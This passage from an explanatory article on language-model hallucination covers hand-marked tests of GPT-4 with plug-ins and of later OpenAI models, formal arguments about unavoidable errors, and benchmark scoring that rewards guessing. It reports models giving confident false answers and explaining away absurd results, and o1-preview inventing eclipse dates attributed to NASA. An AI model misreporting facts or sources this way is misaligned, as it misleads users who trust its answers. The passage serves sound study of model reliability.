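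When GPT-4 did call Wolfram Alpha, it could fail to get a usable reply. In one problem, it had to sort eleven events, including the Hundred Years' War, by starting date. GPT-4 queried Wolfram Alpha for the war's date 40 times, using phrases such as "Hundred Years War period". Wolfram Alpha kept returning a different conflict, the rivalry between the Capetian and Plantagenet dynasties, which it dated from 1159 to 1259. GPT-4 did not use those dates or supply its own, and it never finished the list. In the next problem, which was to sort the same events by ending date, it used no plug-in and correctly dated the war from 1337 to 1453.

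Another problem was to find the distance between two stars in astronomical units (one unit is the average distance from the earth to the sun). The Wolfram Alpha version found the distance in meters but could not convert it, despite eight calls to the tool. Aaronson argued for generous partial credit when GPT-4 failed at a trivial last step, and this answer received 0.75 points.

The plug-in could also supply correct facts without improving the answer. In twelve problems, GPT-4 had to say whether three cities, taken in order, run clockwise or counterclockwise on a map. The Wolfram Alpha version looked up the cities' coordinates but then judged the direction without calculating it. It got five right, while guessing would get six on average. The Code Interpreter version got nine right without looking anything up. Neither version used its plug-in to sort lists, although a short program would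 have done so perfectly. On one list, the Code Interpreter version gave the right date for every event but put only a quarter of the pairs in the correct order.

Davis and Aaronson emphasize this poor interface between GPT-4 and its plug-ins, and Hicks and colleagues also discuss it. But most of the errors on the arbitrary numerical problems had another cause. The Wolfram Alpha version got 23 of these problems completely wrong. Davis and Aaronson attribute 8 of the 23 errors to misunderstanding the problem and another 8 to analyzing it wrongly. In one problem, for example, GPT-4 had to find the height of the water in a cylinder after someone puts a stone cube in it. It subtracted the volume of the cube from that of the water, as if the cube had removed some, and answered 2.72 centimeters instead of 5.25. More accurate arithmetic would not have corrected this mistake. A better interface would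 have helped with the problems about the stars and the Hundred Years' War, but the model would have had to reason better to answer the others reliably.

### How GPT-4 worded its wrong answers

Davis and Aaronson scored the answers for correctness but not for how confident they sounded. They chose excerpts for interest, so the excerpts can't be used to calculate how often GPT-4 expressed doubt, but they contain many confident errors.

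Some of the errors are false statements about the world. Asked whether Joe could live 10 miles from Lake Huron and Beth 10 miles from Lake Michigan, with 10 miles between them, the Wolfram Alpha version of GPT-4 answered that the lakes are more than 10 miles apart. They meet at the Straits of Mackinac. Another problem was to find the angle between Sirius and the sun as seen from Vega. The Code Interpreter version answered that the angle depends on the time of year, because "the Earth and Vega both orbit the Sun". Vega is a star about 25 light years away and does not orbit the Sun. Davis and Aaronson recorded this response as "no answer" because GPT-4 never gave an angle, so a count of wrong final answers would miss the error.

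Other answers were impossible. One problem was to find the ratio of the area of a circular region on the earth's curved surface to the area of the flat disk with the same edge. The curved surface is larger, so the ratio must be more than 1, but the Wolfram Alpha version gave 0.578. The correct ratio is 1.108. The published excerpt does not show GPT-4 flagging the error.

In another case the model did flag an odd result, but explained it away. Aaronson asked how much time an airliner would save by flying from New York to Tel Aviv through a straight tunnel in the earth. The Code Interpreter version calculated that the tunnel was slightly longer than the surface route, called this surprising, and attributed it to the earth's not being a perfect sphere. The explanation is nonsense, because a straight line is always the shortest route, but a hurried reader might accept it.

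A caveat could also direct readers to the wrong source of error. One problem was to find how high an airplane would have to be for a passenger to notice 10 degrees of the earth's curvature. The correct height is 98.4 kilometers. The Wolfram Alpha version of GPT-4 gave about 66,728 kilometers, with a caveat that this was a theoretical figure and that the earth bulges at the equator. The bulge makes little difference, but the formula GPT-4 had chosen was completely wrong.

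GPT-4 sometimes expressed doubt where it was useful. Davis asked whether some point on the Nile is exactly 827 miles from a certain mosque in Cairo. After six unsuccessful calls to Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 said that such a point was likely but it couldn't give a definite answer. On another problem, the Code Interpreter version calculated that a molecule would have to travel far faster than light. It said this was impossible and asked the user to check the question, but the error came from its own use of a formula that ignores relativity. The Wolfram Alpha version reported the same result, apparently without comment.

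In these examples, a failed tool call or a visibly absurd result prompted the doubt. The Lake Michigan answer gave no such warning because its argument was orderly and its arithmetic was correct. If this pattern holds generally, tools may make a model more cautious when they return an error, but not when the model has misunderstood the question.

One problem drew both a confident error and an abstention. It asked how many total lunar eclipses took place between Jules Verne's death in 1905 and Neil Armstrong's moon landing in 1969. The answer is 52. The Wolfram Alpha version answered 1, with only a line of code as explanation. The Code Interpreter version said it could not do the calculation and referred the user to NASA's catalog of eclipses.

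Abstentions like this were rare. Of the 22 arbitrary numerical problems that the Code Interpreter version failed, the tables list three as unanswered. Counting the other 19 as hallucinations gives a rate of about 86%. This figure is rough because at least two of those 19 answers carried some warning, and one of the three non-answers was the one about Vega.

Some correct answers also contained false statements. On three of the calculation-free problems, both systems gave the right final answer with an explanation that Davis and Aaronson marked as wrong. On another problem, GPT-4 failed to get figures from Wolfram Alpha for all the gold and uranium ever mined. It suggested that governments often keep uranium data confidential for national security and that gold data is often secret for economic reasons. The search had actually failed because Wolfram Alpha had failed to interpret the question.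 GPT-4 then gave good figures for both metals from published sources, and the answer earned full marks.

### What the test can support

Davis and Aaronson say their problem sets are too small and haphazard to support statistically valid conclusions, and they call the numerical scores "meaningless in themselves". They chose problems that interested them, so someone else could easily have written a set on which GPT-4 scored 30% or 80%.

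They also ran most problems only once with each system, which cannot show whether a model usually gets a question right. They accidentally asked the Code Interpreter version twice for the probability that a random 100-digit number is prime. The first answer was correct, but the second was wrong by a factor of 2.3 because GPT-4 had taken the natural logarithm of 10 to be 1.

The markers also made a few mistakes. In September 2024 they found wording errors in two problems and a miscalculation in one of their answers, though this did not change any scores. They had already dropped another problem after discovering that it was an open question in mathematics. The task was to find the approximate maximum number of 100-bit strings such that any two differ in at least 40 places. Both systems gave 56, the value of a well-known lower bound. The Wolfram Alpha version's answer included a note that the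 true number might be slightly larger, while the Code Interpreter version presented 56 as exact. The exact number is unknown, but it is at least 128.

Marking by hand is useful mainly because it can identify the step that failed. An automatic test would have marked 0.9265 wrong without revealing the missing minus sign. But Davis and Aaronson caution that the explanation a model writes may have little to do with how it arrived at the answer. They trust the explanations more for numerical problems than for yes-or-no questions, because a correct numerical answer usually requires a correct calculation.

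They ran few tests of GPT-4 without plug-ins, which matters most for the dispute about tools. The ones they published suggest that the plug-ins corrected a weakness in arithmetic. Stirling's formula gives an approximate value for 10 factorial, the product of the numbers from 1 to 10, and Aaronson asked how far off it is. The answer is about 30,104, and both systems with plug-ins got it right or very nearly right. GPT-4 alone used the right formulas but made arithmetic errors and answered 3,151,918.53. It made the same kind of mistake on the chlorine problem and on one about the gravitational force between two metal shells, both of which it solved with either plug-in.

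Davis and Aaronson wrote that the plug-ins "significantly enhance" GPT-4's ability to solve these problems, which Hicks and colleagues paraphrased more weakly as a moderate improvement. Neither description is based on a measured difference. Davis and Aaronson acknowledge that they are confident in the comparison but have no experimental evidence for it. Hicks and colleagues were right that GPT-4 remained unreliable with tools, as Davis and Aaronson themselves say. In his post, Aaronson put the success rate on difficult word problems at "maybe a third of the time" and added that better interfaces could bring enormous gains.

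Three other studies that year, listed on Davis and Aaronson's project page, got different results from similar tools. Tanuj Kumar and Mikhail Kats gave GPT-4 with Code Interpreter 13 introductory problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism, running each one ten times. The most frequent answer was correct for all 13. Anjun Zhou and colleagues had the system check its own solutions and take a weighted vote among them, and it solved 84.3% of a large set of high-school competition problems. Xiaoxuan Wang and colleagues, who built their own connections to Python and Wolfram Alpha, found success rates from 19% to 70% depending on the subject. The problems differ too much for these scores to be compared, and together the results make it hard to base a general claim about tools on any one study.

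### Later models on the same problems

OpenAI stopped supporting plug-ins in April 2024, two months before Hicks and colleagues published their paper. In September, Davis gave the 105 problems to o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, without either plug-in. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) reports scores of 24 out of 32, 48 out of 53 and 18 out of 20, or about 86% overall. (Davis lists six problem numbers as wrong in the second set but counts them as five, so that score may be 47.)

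The largest gain came on the arbitrary numerical problems, where the best score in 2023 had been 10. This fits the evidence that most errors there had come from faulty analysis, which a model that reasons better could correct even without the plug-ins. But Davis and Aaronson had put the problems and answers online in August 2023, and Davis raises the possibility that o1-preview learned some of them in training. The rerun cannot rule this out.

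Many of the remaining errors were on spatial questions, including five of the eight eclipse questions and one about distances from lakes. This time the Lake Michigan question was not among the errors, but the entropy question was.

o1-preview invented dates for lunar eclipses and attributed them to NASA. In 2023, GPT-4 with Code Interpreter had declined to count the eclipses and told the user to consult NASA. The newer model was much more accurate overall, but its error here was more deceptive because a user might not think to check dates that seem to come from an official catalog.

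In June 2025, Davis tested three versions of ChatGPT on 20 problems, 17 of them new (*A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, 2025). He says he tried to write questions that a good college mathematics student could solve but that were unusual enough to confuse a model. The model o4-mini-high scored about 83% with web search and 65% without it. Another reasoning model, o3, scored between 68% and 78%, depending on the partial credit given.

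The gap between 83% and 65% does not show that looking things up improves the model's mathematics. With search on, o4-mini-high solved four problems that it otherwise got wrong, but three were geometry and the other concerned a spiral, so it is unclear what it could have looked up. It gave web references for only one of the 20 problems, where they did not help and its answer was wrong. OpenAI had published almost nothing about what the search setting did, and the difference amounts to only a few problems.

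The three old problems show progress more directly. One is to find how far from its starting point a pendulum's weight lands if someone cuts the cord in mid-swing. Both systems got it badly wrong in 2023. In 2024 o1-preview was nearly right but reversed a sign, and in 2025 all three versions solved it. All three also solved a problem about rotating a cube, which both systems in 2023 and o1-preview in 2024 had failed to solve. All three failed the last of the old problems because they did not distinguish between a satellite passing directly over a place at 40 degrees north and the satellite crossing the plane that contains that circle of latitude.

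Davis found that most of the errors in 2025 were ones a person might make. For example, o3 and o4-mini-high with search both overlooked the negative solutions to an inequality. But o3 also gave a probability formula that is negative for many values, a result as impossible as the area ratio of 0.578 in 2023. Without search, o4-mini-high supported one answer with a proof full of obviously false statements.

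Davis thought the most striking failure was on a problem about two regions, one on the left of a page and one on the right. One line cuts each region in half. A second line has one-third of the left region and three-quarters of the right region below it. The task was to say where the lines could cross. The second line has less of the left region below it than the first line does, and more of the right, so the lines cannot cross to the left of the left region or to the right of the right region. A sketch makes this fairly clear, but all three versions answered that the lines could cross anywhere. Two gave vague, incoherent proofs, and o3 gave no justification.

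Davis calls himself a notorious AI skeptic in the report, but he considered the best version's high score the main result. He concluded that it had largely mastered mathematics at this level, meaning that it would take a lot of work to assemble a varied collection of such problems that it could not solve. He had not reached a similar conclusion from either of the earlier tests. As of January 2026, Davis's list of tests in *Reports on Informal Experiments* included no later one on mathematics.

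In November 2026, models solved a problem far harder than any Davis had tested. Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Most answers to ordinary questions have no such check, so we can't tell from these proofs how often a model still makes a mistake like the one about Lake Michigan.

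## Mathematical arguments that some errors are unavoidable

A test like Davis and Aaronson's can show that a model made errors, but not that later models must make them too. Several researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, starting from the statistics of training text, the scoring of benchmarks, the limits of what any program can compute, or the way models write one token at a time. Their conclusions depend largely on how they define an error, and especially on whether they allow the model to answer "I don't know".

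### Facts that appear once in the training text

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often a model should be expected to make things up when its pretraining has gone well. They consider "factoids", plausible statements that nobody could work out from other facts. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A sum is not a factoid, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic from examples and use them to work out the answer.

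Their assumptions mostly make the model's task easier. The training text is a random sample of documents, each with at most one factoid, and every factoid in it is true. False factoids vastly outnumber true ones. Given the training text, all the factoids it leaves out are equally likely to be true. The model writes freely instead of answering a question.

The theorem applies to models that are calibrated in the sense that they produce statements about as often as those statements appear in real text. Factoids that such a model writes with a probability of one in a million, for example, appear in real text with an average frequency of one in a million. This kind of calibration measures how well the model imitates text, not how well it can report its confidence in an answer.

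The proof also uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of training statements that appear exactly once indicates how often real text states a fact that the training text lacks.

Suppose that share is 20%. Real text then states unseen facts about 20% of the time, so a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to unseen factoids. It cannot tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. For at least 99% of training sets, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

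false share of output ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

Here M is the share of training statements that appear exactly once, C measures how far the model is from calibration, F/H is the ratio of true factoids to false ones, and n is the number of training documents. The left side is a share of everything the model writes, while the hallucination rate defined earlier leaves out correct answers.

Kalai and Vempala give the example of posts about people's lunches, half of which might appear only once in the training data, making M 0.5. If the model's miscalibration, C, is 0.05, there is one true factoid for every million false ones, and the model trains on a million documents, then the lower bound on its false share is 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 44%. Kalai and Vempala also describe a crude but nearly calibrated model whose false share is no higher than M, so nobody can prove a much higher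 minimum without further assumptions.

More training data would not necessarily help, because in many kinds of data a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection grows.

However, the theorem does not explain some of the best-known errors, such as invented references. Books and articles usually appear many times, in publication lists, on authors' web pages and in other works, so M should be low for them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity to store so many facts. Court decisions are also cited in later decisions, so the theorem may not explain *Varghese* either.

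Despite its title, the paper states that the result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". Post-training can reduce false statements by making the model imitate text less faithfully.

### Writing statements and judging them

"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 OpenAI preprint by Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extends this work to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Its argument is based on the idea that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors.

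To make this precise, the preprint sets up a test in which half of the items are valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked evenly at random. Any base model can take the test by a simple rule, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The bound is

err ≥ 2 × err_test − V/E − δ.

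The left side is the probability that the model writes an error. On the right, err_test is the share of test items that the rule misjudges, V is the number of valid statements, and δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. δ compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements the rule accepts with how often those statements occur in the training source.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each error is 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates any error the rule accepts with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. The rule can also wrongly reject valid statements. Suppose the rejected ones account for 10% of real text, and so for 5% of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 10% of its probability to statements below the threshold. The valid statements among these have a total probability of at most V/E, because each has a probability of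 no more than 1/E, and errors make up the rest of the 10%.

Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions a certain person but always answers questions about birthdays with a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364. A base model that knows nothing about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes up half of the test, so its error rate is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

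If the model always replies "I don't know", the rule still rejects the right date and gets half of the test wrong, but δ rises to 1 because the model gives all its probability to a reply that never appears in the text in this situation. The bound falls below zero, and the model makes no errors.

For a large set of unrelated facts, the preprint derives a version of the earlier result:

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

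N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million about people it mentions once and 80 million about 4 million people it mentions 20 times each. Then s is 20%, although the people mentioned once are 83% of the people. For a calibrated model, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. The preprint constructs a calibrated model that would get at most about 20.1% wrong here, so the bound is close to the best possible.

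The model may correctly recall every birthday it has seen only once. The number of these birthdays matters because it indicates how often a question will concern someone the text left out. The calculation assumes that people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, so a user who asks only about celebrities should see far fewer errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling that probability would improve its predictions, and training would normally do this. Kalai and colleagues add that removing errors from the training text and including examples of "I don't know" would not solve the problem. A calibrated base model reproduces how often the text abstains on a question, which need not match how often the model itself lacks the answer. They also report that a later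 experiment by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the predicted link between facts seen once, calibration and false statements.

Other errors in this framework come from the design of the model. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model can use only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If "she" and "he" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Models that use the whole sentence don't have this problem, so a minimum error rate proved for one design may not apply to later ones.

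Some problems are hard for models of every design. For example, a model that cannot break a secure code cannot reliably decrypt a message written in it. If the model is calibrated and its training text always gives an answer, it will nearly always answer incorrectly. But here too, "I don't know" is a valid reply.

### How scoring rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain more often, and the next section covers experiments that do this. OpenAI's preprint argues that the usual way of scoring benchmarks discourages abstaining. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. The same is true of a model with a search engine when its search fails to find the answer.

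The preprint proposes telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 30% sure can expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points from answering, so it does better to abstain.

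| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 30% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, and the 2026 version corrects it. Several entrance exams in India penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT used to. The proposal is unusual in stating the penalty in each question and in doing so in the main benchmarks, not only in special tests for hallucination.

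Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which tests software repairs; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations, scores 5 or 6, and a reply that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could easily score 3 or 4, so even this benchmark may rate an invented answer higher.

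The survey covered only prominent benchmarks. HELM, the collection behind one of the four leaderboards, also includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but that test belongs to a separate safety leaderboard. In one of the test's questions, the model must say who probably planted a bomb, given only that a Christian and a Muslim both ran from the scene. Some other benchmarks, such as Artificial Analysis's test, deduct points for wrong answers.

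An experiment in the 2026 version shows how scoring models on accuracy could discourage a useful safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 and three other leading models answer each factual question twice. A model abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. This reduced the share of questions GPT-5 answered correctly from 49% to 42%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it lower with the safeguard than without it. But the published scores imply that the safeguard also reduced the share it answered wrongly from about 44% to 14%.

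Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question. With this change, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty they tried. It helped even when there was no penalty for wrong answers, because in that case they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The argument about scoring identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how many errors the incentive causes. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations influence models through developers, who use scores to choose data, designs and training methods. Developers may also have commercial reasons to prefer a model that answers. They can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini when most major benchmarks gave no credit for declining to answer.

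Stating the rule also makes the test less like ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues accept that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model that follows a stated threshold might still guess when there is none.

### Questions constructed to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the theory of computation to make a broader claim. They treat a model as a program that takes any text as input and always returns some text. For each input, a "ground truth function" gives the only correct output. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives the wrong output for at least one input.

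The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and a list of all possible questions. The table shows the start of both lists, with made-up numbers as the models' answers.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
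| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 2 | **6** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The correct answer to each question is defined as the number on the diagonal plus one, so Model 0 gets question 0 wrong, Model 1 gets question 1 wrong, and so on. A program can compute these correct answers by running each model on the question with the same number and adding one to its answer.

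A small change makes every model fail infinitely often. The correct answer to each question must now differ from the answers of every model whose number is no higher than the question's. For example, the correct answer to question 2 must differ from 1, 9 and 6. Model 2 will therefore get question 2 and every later question wrong.

The proof covers any list of models that a program can generate. Xu and colleagues note that all current language models belong on such a list, because they finish their computations within a limited time. The proof also covers any single model, which is a list with one entry, regardless of its design, training data or prompt. The result still holds when a model is given a search engine or a calculator, if the combined system is still a program of this kind.

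The result is correct but tells us little about ordinary questions. Xu and colleagues construct the answer key after they have fixed the list of models. They prove that for every model there is some answer key it fails to match, but not that there is one key, such as the facts about real court cases, that every model must fail to match. The program that produces the answer key gets every question right, but it is not on the list. The same proof applies to any conventional program that answers questions, so it does not identify a weakness specific to language models.

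Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. This is true in the sense that someone could ask a model to compute one of these constructed functions, but it does not show that people often do.

Infinitely many errors can also be extremely rare in practice. Suppose half of all requests are question 0, a quarter are question 1, an eighth are question 2, and so on. A model that gets question 20 and every later question wrong makes infinitely many errors, but it answers only about one request in a million incorrectly. A published reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), accepts the proof but distinguishes whether errors exist from how often they occur.

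The most important limitation here is the definition of an error. Each question has only one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the answer key contains something else. A model that declined every question would still hallucinate by this definition, although it would never make a confident factual error.

Later extensions have the same limitation. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) adapts the proof to models that assign probabilities to several answers, by making the most probable answer wrong. In its example, a model is asked to write a grammatical sentence that it cannot write. Any sentence the model produces fails the task, and the paper also counts a refusal as a failure.

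Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add an argument from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. A model that always answers "yes" or "no" must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it made only a finite number of errors, a programmer could attach a list of corrections and solve the halting problem.

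But a model could avoid ever giving a false answer by running the program for an hour, answering "yes" if the program stopped, and otherwise saying "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues consider refusal but treat it as a sign that the model is incomplete. The model is incomplete, but refusing to answer is not making a false statement.

They also argue from storage. A model has a finite size, so it cannot contain the answers to an unlimited number of unrelated questions. This is a good reason to expect gaps in what a model knows, but not a reason for it to fill those gaps with inventions. (One of their other proofs, that every model errs infinitely often, contains a slip. It relies on the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k, so the construction catches each model only once. The proof by Xu and colleagues avoids this.)

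Müller and colleagues infer that, if Xu and colleagues are right, the practical aim should be to manage and disclose hallucinations rather than eliminate them. That is sensible advice for a system that has to answer everything. But Xu and colleagues' proof would apply equally to a model that made one error a day and one that made an error in every other answer, so it doesn't establish how many hallucinations there will be to manage.

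### Errors that compound from token to token

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized a simpler argument in talks in 2023. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the model can never return to it. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.01, (1 − e)^n is about 0.37 for an answer of 100 tokens and about 0.00004 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. LeCun concluded that models writing one token at a time cannot be made reliable without a major redesign.

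The calculation is right, but it assumes that every token has the same independent risk of error and that the model never corrects a mistake. In practice, the risk varies between tokens. The abbreviations and punctuation in a legal citation, for example, are easier to predict than the volume and page numbers. Mistakes also tend to cluster, because a model that has made one false claim may produce more to support it. At an average error rate of 1%, 100 answers of 100 tokens each contain 100 bad tokens in total. About 37 answers will have none if the bad tokens fall independently, but 98 will have none if they all fall in two answers.

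Correcting mistakes makes an even larger difference. Suppose each token still has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, but each token after a mistake has a 20% chance of correcting it. The probability that the answer is free of uncorrected mistakes then levels off at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the answer becomes. These numbers are invented, but models do correct some of their mistakes, as GPT-4 did with its first programming error in Davis and Aaronson's entropy problem.

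Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one token at a time does not in itself cause errors. Any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next token without changing how likely each document is. A source that produced only true statements could therefore also work token by token. OpenAI's preprint compares writing this way to people speaking one word at a time.

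They do allow that a model with limited computing power may begin a sentence it can't easily finish truthfully, such as "Adam Kalai was born on" when it doesn't know the date. But this problem depends on how the model begins the sentence, and training can change that.

Later results also count against LeCun's conclusion. If errors simply accumulated, reasoning models should be less reliable, because they write much more text before they answer. But o1-preview did far better than GPT-4 on Davis and Aaronson's problems, although it may have seen some of the answers in training. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP are stronger evidence. A proof fails if one essential step is wrong, so a system that made frequent errors and never corrected them could hardly have produced one.

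The formula is more useful for an answer with many separate facts. If a biography makes 20 unrelated claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.98^20, or about 67%. A long answer can therefore be mostly accurate and still have a substantial chance of containing a confident factual error.

### What changes when a model may abstain

OpenAI's preprint states that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Its counterexample is a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. The system gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. It would be a poor assistant, but it would never state a falsehood if its database were correct.

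This is consistent with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, who would count most of those abstentions as hallucinations, but it contradicts broader claims, such as that of Mohsin and colleagues that hallucination is an intrinsic property of probabilistic language models. Kalai and colleagues instead describe hallucination as an unintended result of how developers train and evaluate models. Their account is better supported for confident factual errors, because none of the proofs sets a minimum rate of such errors for a model that is free to abstain.

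The preprint cites work by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, and by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, on a trade-off between validity and breadth. For many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones.

The threshold rule shows what this trade-off could look like for factual questions. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions and its confidence matches how often it is right. It is 99% sure of its answer to 600 of them, 80% sure for 300 and 30% sure for 100.

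| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 864 | 136 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 834 | 66 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 594 | 6 | 400 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 removes about half of the errors and only 30 correct answers. Raising it further to 0.9 removes 60 more errors but also 240 correct answers. Six errors remain because the model still answers when it is slightly unsure. To remove those, it would have to learn more, look the answers up or decline every question.

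All of this depends on the model's ability to judge how likely its answers are to be right. If it is 99% sure of answers that are right only 80% of the time, a threshold of 90% will not stop it from giving them. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested had this problem even though the questions stated the rule. No theorem here requires a model to be overconfident. Kalai and Vempala point to several experiments in which a model's internal activity, token probabilities or answers to follow-up questions showed that it was making something up.

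## Laboratory experiments on uncertainty and training

A rule such as "answer only if you are 75% sure" can work only if something inside the model differs between questions it can and can't answer. Researchers have looked for such a signal in models' probabilities, in the disagreement between repeated answers and in models' internal activity, and have found one, but it is inconsistent and often has little effect on how the answer is worded. Other experiments show that training can weaken or strengthen the connection between the signal and the wording.

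### Early experiments on self-evaluation

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested a series of Anthropic's models, nearly all of them base models. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

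"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether a model could judge its own answers to open questions. The model proposed an answer, then estimated the probability that it was true. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and story completion. The largest model was more accurate on the questions where it gave its answer a probability above 50% than on the full set. The method worked better when the model first saw several of its other attempts at the same question. The probabilities were less well calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples.

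Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. A model trained to do this only on trivia could predict, to some extent, which mathematics and programming questions it would get right, but the probabilities it gave for those questions were poorly calibrated. It gave higher probabilities when the prompt included a document relevant to the question.

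To check whether the model had only learned which questions are hard for everyone, the researchers compared two models of about equal ability that were trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. The effect was small, but it suggests that the predictions partly reflected each model's own knowledge.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked a model the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They then calculated the entropy, or unpredictability, of the groups, treating each group's share of the answers as its probability. High entropy means that the answers disagree, which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If five give one date, three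 give another and two give a third, it is about 1.49 bits, and if all ten differ, it is about 3.32 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how well it separated wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, and 0.691 for measuring variation in the exact wording.

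These models date from 2023, but disagreement between answers is still informative in newer ones. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 relies on such disagreement and compares only two answers.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers, giving an entropy of zero. The method can also raise false alarms. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and classed a correct answer as a probable invention.

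### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to find the mechanism that decides whether a model answers at all. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke down its internal activity into "features", patterns that each tend to appear with a recognizable concept, and traced how some features strengthened or suppressed others. For questions about people, they found roughly the following sequence:

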